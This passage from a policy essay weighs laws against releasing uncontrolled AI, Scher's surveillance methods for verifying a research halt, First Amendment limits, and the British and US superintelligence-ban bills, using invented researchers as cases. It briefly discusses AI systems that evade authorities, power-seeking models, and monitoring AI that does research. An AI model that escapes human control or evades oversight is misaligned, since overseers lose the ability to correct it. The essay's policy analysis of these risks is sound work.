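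If Eriksen carried out his plan, he might be hard to prosecute under American federal law. The main offence of stealing trade secrets requires an intention to benefit someone other than the owner economically, so it would cover taking the weights to sell them but not taking them out of pity. The main computer-crime law might not apply either, because Eriksen is entitled to access the weights. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who was entitled to search a database did not break that law by searching it in exchange for a bribe. California's law against taking computer data without permission would fit better, but its maximum sentence is three years, which seems light for releasing a system that nobody can control.

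A legislature could fill the gap by making it a crime to deliberately release an uncontrolled AI system. Unlike the offence Bengio suggested, this would apply whether or not anyone had designed the system to pursue its own interests. It would cover Eriksen whatever his motive and would not affect the other four. Since the law also punishes attempts, the police might be able to arrest him once he had rented a server and begun the transfer.

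The threat of prison would deter some people more than others. A thief who wants to spend the money has to worry about getting caught, but someone who expects the freed AI to take over the world may not expect the prison system to survive. For that person, the requirement for a second signature matters much more than the threat of prison.

### Watching the researchers

All these rules assume that companies will go on building more powerful systems. People who think nobody could control a superintelligence want governments to stop that work, which would require a way to check that it had stopped. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) offers 28 possible methods, assuming an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction by AI.

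Controlling computer chips would not be enough to enforce a halt, because researchers would keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips to develop. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small, so inspectors would also have to watch people.

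Scher calls researchers "high-risk" if they are relatively likely to do important forbidden research, either because their permitted work resembles it or because they have the skills and resources. He leaves open which research governments should forbid. He thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number of people who matter to the most advanced AI, but the range runs from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. All five invented researchers would be high-risk, regardless of their opinions.

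If a government adopted most of Scher's methods, Brandt would register his research plans with inspectors before starting. Software on his work computer would record what he did, and an AI system would read his code and flag anything that looked forbidden. Inspectors might work full-time in his office. Under the strictest version, he would work in a secured building without his phone. Several colleagues from different divisions would regularly sign statements that no forbidden research was under way, and officials could interview him. Before publishing a paper, he would have to submit his results so inspectors could check that none came from forbidden research.

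Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the best ways to find secret projects, and that automated checks would work best at known companies. He also suggests rewarding whistleblowers. The US financial regulator gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

He also includes polygraphs. He admits their reliability is unproven but thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. At the 16% false positive rate the National Research Council gives for more suspicious examiners, testing 30,000 honest researchers would produce about 4,800 false alarms to investigate.

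The search for secret projects could also lead governments to consider researchers' opinions again. Scher suggests that intelligence agencies start by identifying people who are likely to do forbidden research, and one of the groups he worries about is rogue academics, who may have ideological motives. An agency doing this would probably take an interest in Dunne's remarks at dinner. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

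This kind of surveillance may matter less if AI systems take over most AI research. Inspectors could monitor the systems, which would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring researchers, but copies of an AI are much harder to find than people.

### What the US Constitution allows

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, compare two ways the American government could restrict AI. It could require official approval before a company trains or releases a model, or it could classify research so that scientists need permission to publish it. They find that an approval requirement would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, while classification would face a much harder test.

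The difference depends partly on whether software counts as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption program, challenged export rules that required a licence to publish it. A district court agreed that his code was a form of expression. The appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, the version that instructs a machine, and the case never reached the Supreme Court. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Even if the Amendment did protect models, they expect courts to accept an approval system with proper procedures.

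When the government stops a scientist from publishing, it imposes a "prior restraint", which blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it later. Courts presume such restraints are unconstitutional. Mark and Scher think the government would have to show that publication posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. That would be difficult to show for a paper on a better training method, which might be one of many small steps towards a dangerous system.

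The government has classified nuclear weapons designs since the 1940s, even when private citizens work them out for themselves. Courts have hardly tested this rule. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

There is good evidence, though, that withholding one result can slow a rival down. In 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard and some colleagues withheld measurements showing that graphite could be used in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made their own measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. But Szilard and his colleagues kept the secret voluntarily, before the government required it, and they could still show each other their results.

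An approval system has other legal problems. Mark and Scher expect that Congress would have to pass a law, because courts don't let agencies claim such large powers on their own. They also think the agency's procedures might then be too slow for AI. They see little danger from the constitutional right to due process if the law makes clear what a developer is entitled to and when. An approval system doesn't require anyone to state a belief. But if the government may not refuse Dunne a licence because of his hopes, it might also be unable to stop Brandt from publishing a dangerous method.

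### The British bill

The bill that Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026 would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in Britain. Its definition of superintelligence, quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), covers any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can overcome or evade the authorities. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill and published a version as the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*.

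Under that draft, developing superintelligence intentionally or recklessly would carry a sentence of up to life in prison. So would intentionally working on automated AI research, which the leading companies are already doing. It would also be an offence to try to improve certain skills in an AI system, such as hacking or manipulating people without meaningful human direction. Inspectors could enter business premises and test systems, and staff who reported offences would be protected from retaliation.

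Under this draft, Dunne could keep praising AI successors, but he would have to stop building them. Brandt could also be prosecuted if he trained a model to hack so that he could practise catching it, and he could not defend himself by saying that the training was part of other research. Abbott could be reckless even if she sincerely saw no danger, because the court would ask whether a reasonable person with her knowledge would have gone ahead. Brandt's memos about the danger might be evidence that he had foreseen it. So opinions can still matter under a conduct rule, because prosecutors use them to prove what someone knew or intended.

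The government refused to back the bill on the day Sobel introduced it, but was "exploring" narrower measures, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers then asked Burnham to support the bill, and that the government answered that a ban was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled the second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November. The bill was unlikely to get much further without government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. On 18 November, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) reported that Lake, a Welsh MP, would lead a debate calling for regulation.

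### The American bills

Senator Bernie Sanders announced his plan for a ban on 3 September, the day OpenAI released Astra, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He introduced S. 5493 on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced a House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

The two bills would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House bill's pause would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, roughly the estimated figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Nobody could train or modify such a system during the pause.

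Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare this with the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Employees who don't make decisions could instead face a ten-year ban from the industry, according to *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a news report by Hong Kong's HK01. The ban would resemble losing a licence, but for something the employee had done rather than for their views.

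The definition of superintelligence is very wide. According to the sponsors' summary, it includes a system that merely matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said that Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, so the permanent ban might cover a product that companies already sell.

Some AI company employees support the bill. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games."

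Both bills went to committees and will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, but their sponsors can reintroduce them. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, wants a pause and a ban to top the new agenda. Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. President Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators. Even if every Democrat voted to override, about 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join them. Wiblin thinks any strong standalone bill will be difficult to pass.

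### Equal treatment and lost research

A ban on superintelligence would apply equally to people of all opinions, but it would stop far more research than a belief test. By Critch's highest guess, excluding everyone who would accept human extinction would remove about 10% of AI developers. Scher guesses that a halt would cut total effort on the most advanced AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. If both guesses are right, the ban would stop at least nine times as much work as the belief test.

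Some of that work might have made AI safer. Brandt learns about power-seeking by studying advanced systems, and a pause on modifying them would interrupt his experiments too. Abbott could also complain that the rule is neutral only in its wording. Legislators would be closing her project because they had accepted Brandt's prediction and rejected hers.

Supporters of a ban can answer that every safety law is based on a prediction. A speed limit applies even to drivers who are sure they can handle 100 miles an hour, and people don't regard it as persecution for that belief. Abbott could still publish her arguments and campaign for repeal, and she wouldn't have to lie to keep her job. Miotti adds that a ban would allow other AI development to continue. That fits his stated aim, but the British draft's rules on automated research would restrict much more than finished superintelligences.

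The two kinds of restriction also damage knowledge differently. A belief test removes people on one side of a disagreement, so the remaining evidence may be lopsided. A halt removes neither side but leaves both with less evidence to discuss. Someone who thinks the next experiment could kill everyone would accept that loss, but someone who thinks the danger is remote would consider a halt much worse than losing a few colleagues. A halt could also delay useful medicines as well as dangerous machines.

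### Decisions that rules can't settle

Conduct rules work on what other people can observe, such as a copied file or a missing test. Some of the most important decisions at an AI developer are harder to judge from outside, such as whether an ambiguous result is good enough or which values engineers should train into a model. A chief executive can also replace a colleague who refuses to give a required second signature.

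A board with the legal power to remove a chief executive may not be able to make the removal last. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and five days after the dismissal the company announced that Altman would return and most of the directors would leave.

This is the best remaining reason to care about character and outlook, and it applies to only a few posts. A board filling one of them could ask candidates what they would do if they believed a model was wiser than humanity and the public wanted it switched off. Dunne might honestly say that he would switch it off. The board could then spend weeks talking to his former colleagues and examining what he did when following a rule was against his interests, which no company could do for 5,000 people. It should examine Abbott's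 overconfidence just as carefully, since an executive who dismisses a real warning could do as much harm as one who welcomes the outcome it describes.

Candidates can still lie, and directors may prefer people who share their opinions. If a founder who controls the company is running the project, only a law that applied to the project itself could stop it.
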